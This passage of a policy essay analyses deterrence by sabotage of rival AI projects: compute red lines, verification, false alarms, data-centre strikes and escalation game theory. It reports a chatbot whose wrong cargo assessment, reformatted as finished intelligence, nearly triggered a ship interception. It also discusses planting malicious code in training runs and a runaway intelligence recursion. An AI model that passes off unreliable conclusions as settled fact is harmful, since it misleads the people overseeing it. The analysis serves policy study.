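Abecassis concludes that states should draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip manufacturing or at the concentration of chips in data centres. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development rather than interrupt it at the last moment. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI, but rivals could monitor compliance by watching for large facilities that take a long time to build.

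A limit on the size of a single training run gives much less warning than a limit on chips. The size of a run is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. If a treaty set a limit of 10²⁶ operations and each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 230 days, and a site with 100,000 chips would reach it in about 23.

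A developer could also evade the limit by stopping a run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later continuing to train the same model as a "new" run, so the limit would have to cover all the operations used to train the model. More efficient training methods also weaken the limit. If they halve the necessary compute every year, after three years 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations will achieve what 10²⁶ did at the start, and the limit will have to fall by seven-eighths to stay as strict.

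Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about a recursion, which could begin with existing models. A limit on training would miss it, because running thousands of research agents takes chips but not a giant training run. Only a limit on chips, or on how their owners use them, would cover this case.

An early red line is difficult to set because companies have already passed many of the points where governments could have drawn it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the biggest site operating in September, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Governments that wanted to restrict the concentration of chips would now have to shrink or monitor such sites, not just forbid them.

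### Whether threats can win the transparency they need

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can credibly threaten a rival only if it can tell when the rival has crossed the line. If detecting this requires inspections, the state needs them before it can make the threat that is supposed to secure them.

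A state could avoid this circularity by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis says this appears to be unprecedented and notes that states have good reason to resist such blackmail. A government that gave in would also have a strong incentive to show inspectors as little as possible, so the state making the threat could not simply trust the inspections.

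Hendrycks and Khoja propose a more gradual approach, in which deterrence starts with what states can do alone and develops into agreed verification. The transparency that states build to detect a recursion could later support other lines with wider safety margins. This works if states can monitor at least one line without help. Large concentrations of chips are the best candidate, so the answer to Abecassis's objection depends partly on his own proposal. A state could start with a crude line on new data centres, then use the inspections it gains to replace it with a narrower line on what happens inside them.

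Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. They add that the law often relies on loose terms such as "reasonable", while tax law, which tries to be exact, is particularly fragile. Precise rules make loopholes easier to find, and uncertainty about where a line falls may keep a cautious actor well away from it.

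They admit that a red line can be too vague. A threat to respond to "AGI" would not shape anyone's expectations, because the term has no agreed meaning. They propose that governments continually discuss how each would respond to particular developments, with mild sabotage as a last-resort signal.

Their examples support ambiguity about the response better than ambiguity about the violation. Everyone would know if the American power grid had gone down. In court, a judge hears both sides before deciding what was reasonable. Over Taiwan, the doubt is only about whether American forces would fight. With a secret AI project, however, both the line and the facts may be unclear, and the state that feels threatened judges for itself whether the line was crossed. Vague lines are therefore safest when the response to crossing them is a first warning or a demand for information, while a severe attack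 needs a line that both sides could recognise.

### Ways of watching a rival's projects

**Espionage.** Spies and hackers can reach the evidence that matters for red lines on research and capabilities, such as test results, internal plans and records of what AI agents are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold argues that spying is easier for China, because American companies have lax security and operate in an open society. American agencies have to penetrate companies with close ties to a government that can watch its own people with few restrictions, though they learn something from the models that Chinese firms publish openly.

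Espionage can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. Arnold notes that the access a state uses to monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the secrets behind that progress, and the victim cannot tell which the state intended. Botched spying missions almost led to dangerous escalation even during the Cold War, when both superpowers tolerated a good deal of spying.

**Satellite images and power use.** Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections of large data centres during construction. Analysts can estimate how many chips a site can run from its power. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws 1.5 kilowatts, the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 could run about 630,000 chips. The estimate would be 946,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each, or 473,000 at 2 kilowatts.

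So power use gives a rough idea of capacity but almost no idea of its purpose. At the speed assumed earlier, 630,000 chips would pass a limit of 10²⁶ operations in under four days, and no analyst could distinguish those days from ordinary business from photographs alone. Although images can give months of warning that a state is building capacity, they may give no warning that it has started to misuse it.

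Private firms can now do some of this monitoring with public data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Chinese firm that boasted of locating more than 100 American warships within days by comparing ship and flight records. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications. Data centres would be harder to monitor this way because they broadcast nothing about the work inside them, whereas ships and aircraft often broadcast their positions.

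**Chip accounting.** Advanced chips come from few factories, so a state could try to count how many leave each factory and where they go. But small counting errors matter. If the factories make 5 million chips and 3% go uncounted, those 150,000 chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days.

Smuggling is one source of such errors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told American senators in December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Location reporting would do little about undeclared chips that a country makes in its own factories.

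A state might accept monitoring that shows how it uses its chips without showing how it builds its models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly run technical office would receive narrow extracts from these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the figures did not match, the office could ask for managed access, a visit with limits on what inspectors see.

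Hardware could help detect violations. Daley describes chips that use cryptography to attest to what they have been doing without disclosing details of the training process. Inspectors could check a random sample rather than every chip. If an operator had diverted 1% of its chips to a secret project, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only the chips on record, so this method depends on good chip accounting.

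### The test-ban dispute of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban required visits to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. They disagreed about other things too, but the number of inspections mattered because each visit offered both reassurance and a chance to spy. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

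Neither number came from a technical calculation. Daley treats each as a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Suppose 50 ambiguous tremors occur in a year and one of them is a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If ten of the 50 were tests, three inspections would have a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven would have an 81% chance. Occasional inspections therefore work much better against a long programme of violations than against a single one, which is a problem for AI if one undeclared run could be dangerous.

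Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse in the case of AI. He builds on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who hold that access which reveals compliance may also reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit in a war. Hiding more from inspectors protects secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also helps them infer secrets from whatever they see, which gives the host a reason to show them less. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

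Daley's imaginary agreement aims only to give warning, and it lets both sides continue developing AI. That is easier to accept than a limit on capabilities, but he thinks it would appeal to both sides only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected to win outright would gain nothing by telling its rival how close it was. Verification may therefore be hardest to obtain in the situation that the MAIM proposal is mainly meant to prevent. Even with a good warning system, the treaty that sets it up would have to settle who punishes violations.

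### Missed projects

A state cannot stop a rival's bid it hasn't noticed, and a rival has little reason to hold back if it expects to go unnoticed. In the earlier example, sabotage had about an even chance of blocking a project when the deterrer had a 0.9 chance of noticing it. If the chance of noticing falls to 0.5, the chance of blocking the project falls to 0.28.

Arnold thinks that governments are likely to miss important progress because they watch compute, chips and data centres, which are the easiest things to count, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had on comparable systems. Its developers gave better algorithms as one of the reasons. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations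 said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence agencies had given them no clear warning.

The episode shows that spies can overlook an advance in efficiency, but DeepSeek made this one easier to detect by publishing its model. A company seeking dominance would keep its progress secret. Arnold adds that its government might spread false information, perhaps with the help of AI, to make the project look less advanced than it was.

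The number of places to watch makes the task harder still. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some across several sites, and that there are more in allied countries. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspection will cope if development becomes less centralised, but Arnold objects that the necessary tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. He wants states to follow many more indicators, including talent and energy. This would help more against a slow bid than against a sudden breakthrough, which might leave few signs until the project was nearly complete.

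### False alarms

A state can also attack a project that was never a threat. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Officials in Washington then activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates.

Such mistakes could outnumber correct alarms even if the analysts were good. Suppose a state watches 100 large projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. Its analysts have a 90% chance of recognising that one, and they raise false alarms over 5% of the others. On average, they raise 0.9 correct alarms and about 5 false ones, so about 15% of alarms are correct. This percentage falls further if real bids are rarer.

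In the spring of 2026, a false alarm nearly led to a military operation. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American armed forces claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026) report, citing four people familiar with the episode, that the military then planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of the four sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

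Schuler (2026) explains in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard report format, which apparently made them look like ordinary, finished intelligence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it found no single standard across the armed forces and intelligence agencies for checking AI-generated material.

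The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If it is accurate, having people present was not enough of a safeguard. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot misled the military while humans were directly supervising it. The operation was stopped because someone went back to the underlying evidence in time.

Officials would have less opportunity to discover such a mistake with an AI project. A boarding party would have found out what was on the ship, but hackers who corrupt a training run may never learn whether the project was dangerous. Unlike parts of a nuclear weapon, a forbidden AI project has no agreed description that officials could compare with the evidence. Officials who fear that a rival is days from a decisive lead would also feel pressure to strike before checking.

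Deception adds to the problem. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warns in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. A third party that wanted the United States and China to fight could forge signs of a secret project. After enough forgeries, officials might also dismiss a genuine warning.

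Requiring a second, independent confirmation before acting would remove most false alarms. If the second check in the earlier example is as accurate as the first, about 77% of the alarms that pass both are genuine, up from 15%. However, the state would also miss a real bid 19% of the time instead of 10%. The two checks must also be separate. The report about the Chinese ship drew on public and classified information, but a single chatbot had interpreted all of it.

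## Whether sabotage stops an AI project or only delays it

A state that correctly identifies a rival's bid for dominance still has to stop it, and deterrence by denial depends on how thoroughly the state can do that. A government has good reason not to begin a project it expects sabotage to ruin, but if it expects only a year's delay, it might begin sooner instead.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a personal review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Delaney estimates about a 60% chance of such a delay if China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. This estimate accounts for both China's willingness to attack and its ability to do damage. A six-month delay is a much weaker result than a failed project.

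### Why AI projects are easy to damage

Hendrycks and Khoja base their case for sabotage on concentrated hardware, lax company security and fragile chip supplies. Chip supplies matter most for how long the damage lasts, because an attack on a data centre would do far more harm if the attacker also stopped the owner from replacing the chips.

Developers are concentrating their hardware further. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars of the US Naval War College list planned American campuses of 7.2 gigawatts in Montana and 11 gigawatts in Texas. The Texas site would have more than ten times the power of Colossus 2. Such campuses put enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places, and the local power, water and data lines they rely on are targets too.

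Most data centres are also unprepared for an attack from the air. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, explains that their fences, cameras and access controls are meant to keep out spies and saboteurs on the ground. Much of the equipment they depend on stands in the open, so a site can stop working even if the computer halls are intact.

The effects of sabotage can outlast the attack if the victim no longer trusts its own model. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in an American training run, or just claim that it had. American commanders might then refuse to use the model for military work, and much of a decisive advantage would have to come from that work. Restoring an earlier copy helps only if the developer knows which copies are clean.

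### Why they recover

Abecassis, in his paper for MIRI, thinks that most sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies along the way, so they would probably notice the damage before training ended and could return to the last good copy. They would lose only the work done since that copy was saved.

Destroying hardware does more lasting harm but is difficult to do thoroughly. Abecassis's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. He says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. An AI project's chips may differ in design, sit in several places and belong to different organisations, which makes it harder for one attack to reach them all. Operators who noticed the attack could also turn off the power before it spread. He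 thinks it is similarly hard to reach enough of the hardware with missiles and drones.

Suppose a project needs 24 months with all its chips, and its speed is proportional to the number still working. If it permanently loses 11% of them at the start, it takes 27 months. If it loses half, it takes 48. To triple the original time, an attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips and prevent the owner from replacing any.

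Stuxnet shows that even a successful attack can leave most of its target working. But the 11% comes from one attack on one kind of machine, so it is not an estimate of what a cyberattack would do to AI chips. A single data centre may hold many thousands of identical chips that share power and cooling, so damage could spread further there than it did in Iran.

Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer can move its training to another site, and that progress in algorithms does not depend on any particular building. Researchers keep their knowledge when their chips are destroyed. A developer could also prepare for an attack with distributed training, in which several sites train one model and exchange results over a network. With five equal sites, losing one removes only a fifth of the computing capacity. But long-distance links are slower than those inside a data centre. If they waste 15%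 of the computing capacity, a 24-month project takes 28 months even without an attack.

War games offer some evidence that sabotage only delays AI projects. Abecassis reports that in two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the people running a game believe about sabotage, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work.

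### The arithmetic of repeated attacks

An attacker that cannot destroy a project might still hold it back by attacking again and again. Suppose a project needs T undisturbed months, and an attack every k months costs it m months of progress. In each period of k months it gains only k − m months of progress. It therefore advances at 1 − m/k of its normal speed and takes

T/(1 − m/k)

months to finish. With T = 24, m = 2 and k = 6, it runs at two-thirds of normal speed and takes 36 months. It never finishes only if m is at least k, which means that each attack wipes out everything achieved since the previous one.

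| Progress lost in each attack (m), with an attack every 6 months | Time to finish a 24-month project |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 25 months |
| 1 month | 29 months |
| 2 months | 36 months |
| 4 months | 72 months |
| 5 months | 144 months |
| 6 months or more | Never |

These times assume the losses are spread evenly. If each attack came at the end of a six-month period and wiped out the last two months of work, the project would finish in month 34, before the sixth attack.

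Sabotage barely delays a project if each attack destroys little work, but the delay becomes ruinous as the loss approaches all the work done between attacks. Saved copies and early detection are therefore very valuable to the defender. A developer that saves its model every day and notices corruption within a week loses about a week, so two such attacks a year would add only a month to a two-year project. If the corruption went unnoticed for four months each time, the same number of attacks would triple the project's length.

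The attacker also has to keep finding new ways in. If the defender learns enough from each attack to double the time until the next one, from 6 months to 12 and then 24, the project suffers only two attacks. If each attack delays it by two months, it finishes in month 28.

### What a delay is worth

Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a state that sees world dominance as the prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the state has an 80% chance of reaching it before its rivals. If the state expects sabotage to cut that chance to 40%, trying still has an expected value of 40. It will hold back only if restraint is worth more than that, or if someone also threatens punishment. Abecassis concludes that an effective threat would probably have to extend to things other than AI, which would make escalation much more likely.

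A delay can still be worth having if someone makes good use of the time. A rival six months behind could overtake a project that loses a year, if nobody sabotages the rival too. If sabotage slows both equally, the rival does not catch up. For example, if one project needs 24 undisturbed months, the other needs 30, and both lose two months in every six, they finish in 36 and 45 months. The leader's advantage grows from six months to nine.

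Even then, both governments have at least an extra year to negotiate limits and work out how to verify them, and engineers have longer to make the systems safe. This may be the best argument for sabotage for those who mainly fear losing control of AI, because it does not matter to them which side was ahead. The argument fails if the attacks make negotiation impossible, or if both governments cut corners on safety to make up lost time.

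Delay is most valuable once AI has automated most research. In the earlier example, automating 90% of the work made research ten times as fast, so a project stopped for two months would lose 20 months of ordinary progress. But an attacker that waits until then has little time to try again if the first attempt fails.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes this as the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

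AWS divides each region into zones with separate buildings, power and cooling so that the region can survive the loss of one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, along with one in Bahrain. Fire suppression systems added water damage to the structural damage. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

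AWS advised its customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that by September most had re-established their operations elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

The damaged sites fared much worse. Services in the region were still disrupted more than six months after the attack, when AWS announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. It also could not restart several of its Bahraini sites (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, 2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) describes the loss of customer data as permanent. AWS is replacing the damaged infrastructure but has not said when it will finish. Some of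 the damage may date from after March, because cruise missiles hit the Bahraini data centre months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

A single attack can therefore produce very different values of m. An organisation whose data and computers were all at the worst-hit sites lost more than six months of work time and could never recover some of its data. One with a copy elsewhere, and somewhere to run it, could resume without waiting for repairs.

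The Amazon case is still weak evidence about what would happen to a defended AI project, and in one respect it makes recovery look too easy. Cloud customers run many separate jobs and can move them one at a time to wherever there is room, but a large training run needs a huge number of advanced chips at once. The head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. A leading AI developer might therefore have a perfect copy of its model but nowhere to continue training it.

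In other respects, Iran's strikes on data centres make sabotage look too easy. The targets were commercial buildings within range of Iranian drones, in countries Iran was already attacking. Most American and Chinese data centres are on home territory, which Vogt and Kollars think protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. RUSI thinks the strikes served mostly as a message to those who support American forces, and considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work for the United States or Israel. Iran was not trying to stop a particular project, so it could choose whichever sites were easiest to hit. A state that wanted to end a bid for superintelligence would have to find the right sites and keep the work from resuming elsewhere.

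### Stronger defences and the attacks that remain

The strikes have given owners a reason to protect their data centres. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, head of the energy company Constellation, asks who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. One drone would rarely destroy a whole campus, but the difference in cost favours the attacker.

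The clearest evidence of hardening comes from the Emirates, which had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. The redesign includes missile and drone interceptors, and probably blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. The report relies on anonymous sources, who did not say how close the new plan was to approval. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

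Building underground is slower than building on the surface. If it takes three to five times as long, a data centre that could have opened in 18 months would take four and a half to seven and a half years. A developer in a close race could hardly wait that long. Using existing caves, mines and bunkers might save time, and some already house data centres in the United States, China and Europe.

Hardening also complicates the proposal that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage. The Emirates are preparing for Iranian missiles, but the same interceptors and concrete would help protect a bid for superintelligence, and a rival could not tell the owner's purpose from the construction alone. An agreement against fortification would have to allow some ordinary wartime defences, or countries would have to leave expensive infrastructure exposed to hostile neighbours.

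Defence against cyberattack could improve sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for sites that run trained models and protect them from the most advanced state attackers. The design strictly separates parts of the system, uses hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology. However, their fixed software and limited outside connections would suit running a finished model better than doing research, where code changes constantly. Training and research could therefore remain open to sabotage even after models in use were well protected.

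Ordinary AI services are still far from that standard. The American policy group ARI (2026) warns that attackers could take them offline or spread malicious code through the underlying infrastructure while the services seemed to work normally. It argues that no company can defend against such attacks alone and wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and coordinate its protection.

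If cyber defences become strong, a physical attack may be the only way left to stop a project. Suppose a government has a 0.8 chance of ordering a cyberattack on a dangerous project, and the attack has a 0.6 chance of succeeding. The chance of blocking the project is then 0.48. The government has only a 0.2 chance of ordering a missile strike, because it fears war, but the strike has a 0.9 chance of succeeding, so its chance of blocking the project is 0.18. If better security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 0.1, its chance of blocking the project falls to 0.08, and the missile strike becomes the better option. The rival developing the AI then has less reason to expect sabotage, but any sabotage is more likely to start a war.

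For this reason, Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects. Governments would keep a way to disrupt a project without bombing it, and could see more of what their rivals were doing. But weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

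## When states would strike, hold back or race

Even if sabotage only delays an AI project, it may appeal to a state that is falling behind and fears what its rival will do with superintelligence. The leading state could try to calm that fear by promising not to use its power against others, but such promises are hard to believe, a problem political scientists have long studied.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

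War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful settlement should usually leave both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer its rival a fair deal today, but nothing stops it from demanding better terms for itself later. The rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and the shift is large relative to the losses from fighting.

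Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing something worth 100 a year for five years. If they went to war, each would lose 10 and the winner would take everything. If the follower has a 50% chance of winning today, fighting is worth 0.5 × 500 − 10 = 240 to each side, so both would prefer an even split, worth 250 each.

Suppose the follower's chance of winning will drop to 10% after the first year. The leader could then expect 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 from a war, so it would concede at most 50 of the remaining 400. Even if the leader also gave up the whole first year's 100, the follower would get at most 150 by waiting. The follower therefore fights now, although both would have done better under a deal they could trust. If its chance fell only to 45%, waiting could be worth up to 290 and the two could settle. In this example, peace becomes impossible once the follower expects its chance to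 fall below about 33%.

Gradual AI progress resembles the small drop, and an intelligence recursion that quickly produced superintelligence would resemble the large one. In a review for IAPS, Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant, because international pressure would no longer work. The developer could build the promise into the AI itself by training it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would not accept such a tight constraint. Beijing would also need some way to check that the AI really had the rule.

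A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would hurt the state that made it. Delaney points out that even a state certain to win a confrontation might have to divert resources from rapid economic growth, sacrifice trade and perhaps put some of its cities at risk. A dominant United States might therefore leave China alone out of self-interest. But China would be relying on these harms staying large as American AI improved.

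*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a fast race makes war more likely. Kreps worries that governments would have many opportunities to misjudge one another during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to advanced AI. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Powell's argument also favors a slow race, because a sudden shift in power leaves less room for a deal. The transparency Kreps wants would be useful at any speed.

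### The follower's choice

Suppose the follower has a probability d of being dominated if it does nothing, and would lose L if that happened. An attack has a probability σ of averting the domination and costs k, including the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking reduces the follower's expected loss by σdL, so it is worthwhile when

σdL > k

With L = 1,000, σ = 0.5 and k = 50, the tipping point is d = 0.1, so a government would attack if it put the chance of domination at 11% but not at 9%. σ counts only attacks that change the outcome. If the leader is two years ahead, an attack that delays it by two months has a σ close to zero, however much equipment the attack destroys.

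Different kinds of attack have different tipping points. With L still at 1,000, some invented but plausible figures are:

| Form of attack | Chance of averting domination (σ) | Cost (k) | Tipping point (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert hacking | 0.2 | 5 | 0.025 |
| Open attack on power and cooling | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Missile strike | 0.8 | 250 | 0.31 |

A follower that always picked the most worthwhile option would start hacking when d passed 0.025, switch to an open attack at 0.15, and use missiles only above 0.67. It would therefore climb an escalation ladder as its fear grew, even if nobody had agreed on one in advance.

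Attacks are hardest to deter when the attacker has little to lose by trying. Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that making an attack likely to fail does little good if the attacker would lose almost nothing in the attempt. If k is 0.5, an attack with only a 5% chance of averting domination is worthwhile once d exceeds 0.01.

**Errors about d.** No government can measure d, and mistakes about it lead both to needless attacks and to failures to attack when it should. Suppose analysts estimate d correctly half the time, put it three times too high a quarter of the time, and put it three times too low the remaining quarter. The tipping point is 0.1. If the true d is 0.05, the follower should hold back, but a quarter of the time its analysts report 0.15 and it attacks. If the true d is 0.2, it should attack, but a quarter of the time they report about 0.07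 and it holds back. The follower could attack only when the estimate is above 0.2. That would prevent the needless attacks in this example, but it would fail to act against the dangerous project three-quarters of the time.

Experts disagree widely about d because they disagree about whether superintelligence would bring domination. Fearon, whose theory explains why a large shift in power can cause war, doubts that AI would produce such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that the leading state would need either to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one blow or to build a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If 1,000 steps all had to succeed and each had a 99.9% chance, the operation would succeed only 37% of the time. A missile shield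 would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win. A nuclear-armed follower could therefore resist demands that threatened its survival, even from a much richer leader. If Fearon is right, d and L are smaller than the MAIM proposal assumes, and a preventive attack is much harder to justify.

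But Mueller stresses that the follower acts on what it believes. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless. Fearon thinks a deliberate nuclear first strike is unlikely, but he accepts that AI could prompt states to build up and reposition their nuclear forces in dangerous ways.

China might decide to let the United States develop advanced AI first and then copy it. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may expect to use the technology better than the Americans would, and may doubt that the US government could control AI built by a private company. Spying would then be much more useful to China than sabotage, because destroying the American project would also destroy what China hoped to copy.

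Countries that cannot catch up have more reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily reassure Russia.

Delaney's earlier estimate, a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, assumes that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney puts the chance of that expectation at 70%, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war at 60%. Multiplying the three gives a combined chance of about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51% if each chance were 80%, and 13% if each were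 50%.

### The leader's choice

In their RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat of sabotage would give the leading state enough reason to stop, since stopping would set it back about as much as being sabotaged.

This objection is stronger than it may first appear. Let b be the value of success, q the chance that sabotage stops the project, s the value of stopping voluntarily, and f what remains after a successful attack. Leaving out any other costs, the leader continues if

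(1 − q)b + qf > s

If stopping and being sabotaged are equally bad for the leader, f equals s and the condition reduces to b > s. The chance of sabotage no longer matters, because a leader that tries and is sabotaged ends up no worse off than if it had stopped.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would have to pay to protect its project if it continued. Suppose success is worth 100 more than stopping and protection costs 20. The leader would then stop if q, the chance that sabotage succeeds, were above 0.8. But protection also lowers q. If the same spending cut q to 0.5, the leader would pay 20 for an expected gain of 50 and continue. The reply therefore holds only if defences are expensive and not very effective, and it weakens as AI companies improve their security.

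The leader may have a better reason to stop if its rival stops too. If it stops without an agreement, the rival could go on to build superintelligence, which might be much worse for the leader than losing a project to sabotage. Mutual restraint raises s, which a threat alone cannot do.

A state leading the AI race that does not want to stop can try to deter sabotage instead. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States warned in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite such warnings in defence of vague red lines, but the warnings could also protect an American AI project from the attacks on which MAIM depends.

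Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can greatly change the follower's decision. Suppose an open attack carries a loss of 50, as before, and a 2% chance of a nuclear war in which the follower would lose 20,000. The risk of war adds 400 to k, which raises the tipping point for d from 0.1 to 0.9. The follower would then have to be nearly certain of domination before it attacked.

The threat of nuclear retaliation is less convincing for smaller attacks. Mueller thinks there must be some level of sabotage below which nuclear retaliation is very unlikely, although perhaps neither side knows where it lies. An attacker that expects to remain anonymous has even less to fear, but attacks that are easy to hide may do less damage.

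Retaliating only against the follower's AI industry might not be enough to deter a strike. Citing the RAND commentary, Mueller compares a follower that is losing the race to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The leader would therefore have to threaten something else the follower valued, which could spread the conflict well beyond AI.

How the follower interprets sabotage also affects the risk of escalation. The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They call this preemption, but Mueller uses that word for striking just before an enemy attacks, and "prevention" for fighting sooner because fighting later looks worse. He notes that preemptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Sabotaging an unfinished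 AI system would normally be prevention, and the system's owner would probably see the sabotage as aggression and feel entitled to respond.

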